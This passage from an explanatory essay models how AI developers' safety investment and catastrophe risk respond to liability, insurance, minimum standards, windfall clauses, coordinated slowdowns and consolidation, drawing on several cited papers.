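Having a court fine the guilty developer after a catastrophe instead would add almost nothing to the loss its managers already expect. In theory, a fine of 4, or four times the prize, would create the same incentive, since a 10% chance of owing 4 costs 0.4 on average. But the managers know in advance that the company couldn't pay, because the catastrophe would destroy the prize and whatever else the company had to lose.

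Compulsory insurance would help only if the premium depended on each developer's failure probability, in which case it would work like the charge. It would work even if the insurer did not survive to pay the claim, because the developer would pay the premium before any catastrophe.

Liability for smaller accidents is more practical, because the company survives to pay. If a developer expected ten recoverable accidents for each unit of failure probability, a fine of 0.4 per accident would have the same effect as a charge of 4. This works only if the same precautions prevent both smaller accidents and catastrophes, and it gives companies a reason to hide the smaller ones.

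### Minimum standards

A government could instead require every developer to have 21.4 units of safety, the jointly optimal amount for five developers. The total risk would again be 20.5%, and no money would change hands. Each developer would prefer to have less safety, so inspectors would have to keep checking compliance.

A standard can be useful even if it doesn't cover every developer. If it applied to four of the five, the fifth would choose 9 units of safety, up from 7.5 with no standard, because its rivals would be less likely to cause a catastrophe that made its own investment pointless. The total risk would be 25%. In a race where safety work takes time, an unregulated developer would be a much bigger problem, because it could overtake the others.

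In the running example, a weak standard does no harm. A requirement to have at least one unit changes nothing for developers that already have 7.5. But if all five had given up on safety, the requirement would make survival likely enough for each to want more than one unit, and their responses to each other would bring them back up to 7.5.

A weak standard can do harm when one company builds on another's work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The first company sets the system's initial level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety.

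In one of the paper's examples, the two companies share revenue equally and have the same costs. With no regulation, each contributes 0.25 and final safety is 0.5. If the government requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the first company can stop contributing, because the specialist will do all the work itself rather than lose the revenue. Final safety falls to 0.49. The first company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

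Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both companies get part of the revenue, some weak standard for the specialist alone backfires. A requirement at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way. Requirements for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the first company must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both would want to make this agreement without a regulator, but the specialist would have a reason to break it once the first company had done its share.

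Here, unlike in the running example, one company's safety work replaces the other's. Rival developers there can't rely on each other's work, because each has its own system that could fail. A standard is therefore more likely to backfire between a developer and its business customers than between rival developers. Whether it backfires between a developer and its customers still depends on the details of the model, and in a 2026 model of a similar supply chain it doesn't.

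### Sharing the winner's gains

In a windfall clause, developers promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits they make from AI. O'Keefe and others proposed this in 2020. Bova and colleagues added it to the model of a race between teams in which only the winner can cause a disaster, to see whether it would also make the race safer.

In the earlier example of that race, a team with a lead of 0.2 chose a safety level of 0.4 so that its rival wouldn't overtake it. Suppose the winner must give half of its prize to causes that every team values as much as its own profits. Losing is then half as bad, and the winner's safety rises to 0.8. If the winner must give away the whole prize, no team has a reason to reduce safety, and there is no risk.

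Firms will sign only if they value the donations enough. With two firms and capabilities between 0 and 2, the average risk without the clause is 23%, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58 on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If the winner gives everything away, the risk disappears, and each firm's payoff is the value it places on the donations. Both firms therefore gain from the clause if they value the donations at more than about 0.6. With five firms, about 0.33 is enough, because the race is more dangerous and so worth less to each firm.

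The clause must also take effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. And the firms must believe the winner will pay, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such powerful technology might be able to disrupt any legal action against it.

In the running example, the clause could increase the total risk. It removes the contest for the prize, which wasn't what made developers careless. If the winner gives the whole prize to causes that developers don't care about, each has only $d=1$ to lose instead of 1.2, and the total risk rises from 46% to 51%. If every developer values the donation as much as winning the prize, each has 2 to lose, and the risk falls to 36%. With five developers, the clause reduces risk only if each values the donation at more than a fifth of the prize, which is what it would expect to win without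 the clause. The clause is therefore most useful when competition takes time or money away from safety.

### Slowing down together

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow development of their most capable systems so that safety research could catch up. Leaders of several rival companies supported him. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published later that month, examines when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to.

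In its model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed, $g$, and each firm can develop its system at any speed from 0 to 1. Since $g$ is below 1, firms at full speed get further and further ahead of what they know how to make safe. A firm that paces develops at speed $g$, which keeps it level with safety knowledge and carries no risk. A firm's profits grow at a rate $a$ per unit of its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate $b$ per unit of its rival's.

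If both firms race, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(a-b)$ than if both pace. But racing exposes them to a disaster that would end their profits for good. Let $h$ be the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the model's changing risk does.

- If $h$ is below $(1-g)(a-b)$, the extra growth is worth the danger to both firms, and they can't sustain an agreement to pace.
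- If $h$ is above that but no higher than $(1-g)a$, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If $h$ is above $(1-g)a$, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever the other firm does is not.

The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without slowing its rival's. With $g=0.5$, $a=2$ and $b=1$, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, both firms do better if both pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

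Between the two limits, the threat of a new race can sustain an agreement. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either breaks the agreement, both race forever. The threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races. For the agreement to last, each firm must prefer both pacing to both racing when they sign and at every level of capability they later reach.

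Secrecy makes this harder, because a company can develop a system internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. Suppose the rate of disaster is always 0.9 when firms are ahead of safety, and a firm discounts future profits at a rate of 3. Pacing is then worth 0.40 per unit of the firm's starting profit. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival finds out at once, but almost 0.42 if it never does. The agreement holds only if the rival finds out before the cheat gains a lead of about 0.3 units of capability. Companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators work inside them and report on unreleased systems.

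The firms in this model consider only their own profits, so they may race when the public would want them to pace. The model also has only two firms. If ten firms had to pace together, each would have to monitor nine others, and the race could restart if one cheated.

### Fewer developers

In the running example, reducing the number of developers lowers the risk more than cooperation does. The total risk is 16% with two developers that don't cooperate and 20.5% with five that cooperate fully on safety.

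The effect of having fewer developers also depends on whether they close or merge. If four of the five close, the remaining one chooses the lone developer's failure probability of 7.1%. If all five merge and the new company counts all its owners' losses, it has 6 to lose in a catastrophe instead of 2, so it chooses a failure probability of 4.1%.

A government could also favour one company so heavily that the rest stop competing. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one of two developers can make the risk as small as one likes, but that a small subsidy can increase it. A company with a large lead can afford to concentrate on safety, while one with a small lead still has to compete. If one developer has more to lose from a catastrophe and is therefore more careful, subsidising the other is safer in many cases, because the careful one won't cut its own safety as much to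 keep up.

In the running example, even a subsidy that covered all of one developer's costs would leave a 10% risk of catastrophe. The other developer would have no chance of winning, but its system could still fail, and making that system safe would cost as much as before. The risk disappears only if a weaker system is easier to make safe or if only the winner can cause a catastrophe. Safely closing the second developer would be better than subsidizing the first to outspend it.

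The formula leaves out the main argument against a single developer, that whoever controlled it could have enormous power. They might use a perfectly reliable system to do something as bad as the catastrophe. Going from five developers to one lowers the total risk by 39 percentage points with the original safety curve, so the chance of such abuse would have to be very high to cancel the benefit. With the exponential curve, the reduction is less than 4 points, so a 4% chance would be enough. Going from two developers to one lowers the risk by about 9 points with the original curve and 0.8 points with the exponential one.

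The argument for fewer developers is therefore stronger when there are many developers than when there are two. The last merger would give one group complete control, and in the running example it would remove less risk than any of the three mergers before it. If safety is as cheap as the exponential curve implies, even a small risk of abuse is a good reason to keep a second developer.

Several independent AI systems from rival developers can also be safer than one, if the others can contain any that goes wrong. The public could not compare a sole developer's safety record with a competitor's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a concern raised by the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of companies that already dominate the market.

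### Why does another model find that competition raises safety?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) seems to contradict much of this. In its model, competition generally leads companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, whereas competing developers in the running example invest less than would maximise their combined payoff.

His companies are customers of a single AI provider, for example travel agencies that use its language model to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, that agency loses money or reputation. The agency can reduce such accidents by collecting more data and training the model further, and the provider can also make the model safer for everyone.

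The two models differ in who an accident harms. In the running example, one developer's failure ruins all of them, so each developer's investment in safety also helps its rivals. In Tsoy's model, which explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, an accident hurts only the agency that caused it. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes customers from its rivals. Because it ignores the harm to them, it invests more in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole.

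In his formulas, if the provider contributes little, two agencies each aim for about 15% more safety than would maximise industry profits, and five each aim for about 53% more. These figures assume that the agencies' services are fairly similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical) and that accidents fall in proportion as safety data grows.

Adding agencies still makes each one aim for less safety. With the same settings, each of five agencies aims for about 17% less safety than each of two, and each of ten aims for about a third less, because each sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents. The level that maximises industry profits falls faster than each agency's target. Tsoy also finds that more competitors reduce each one's investment in safety.

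Overall safety can still rise as agencies join, because the provider's work makes the model safer for all of them and more customers make that work more profitable. There is also only one provider, so adding agencies doesn't add another company whose system could cause a catastrophe. But the provider may invest less than is best for the industry, since it can't charge the agencies for the full benefit.

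Real AI companies face both kinds of risk. Customers can punish a company whose chatbot is rude or unreliable, so competition may well make companies better at preventing such failures. But a catastrophe that ruins everyone would leave no customers able to punish the company responsible, and customers can't easily tell beforehand how likely a company is to cause one. A company could therefore compete hard to have the best-behaved chatbot while spending too little on preventing a disaster.
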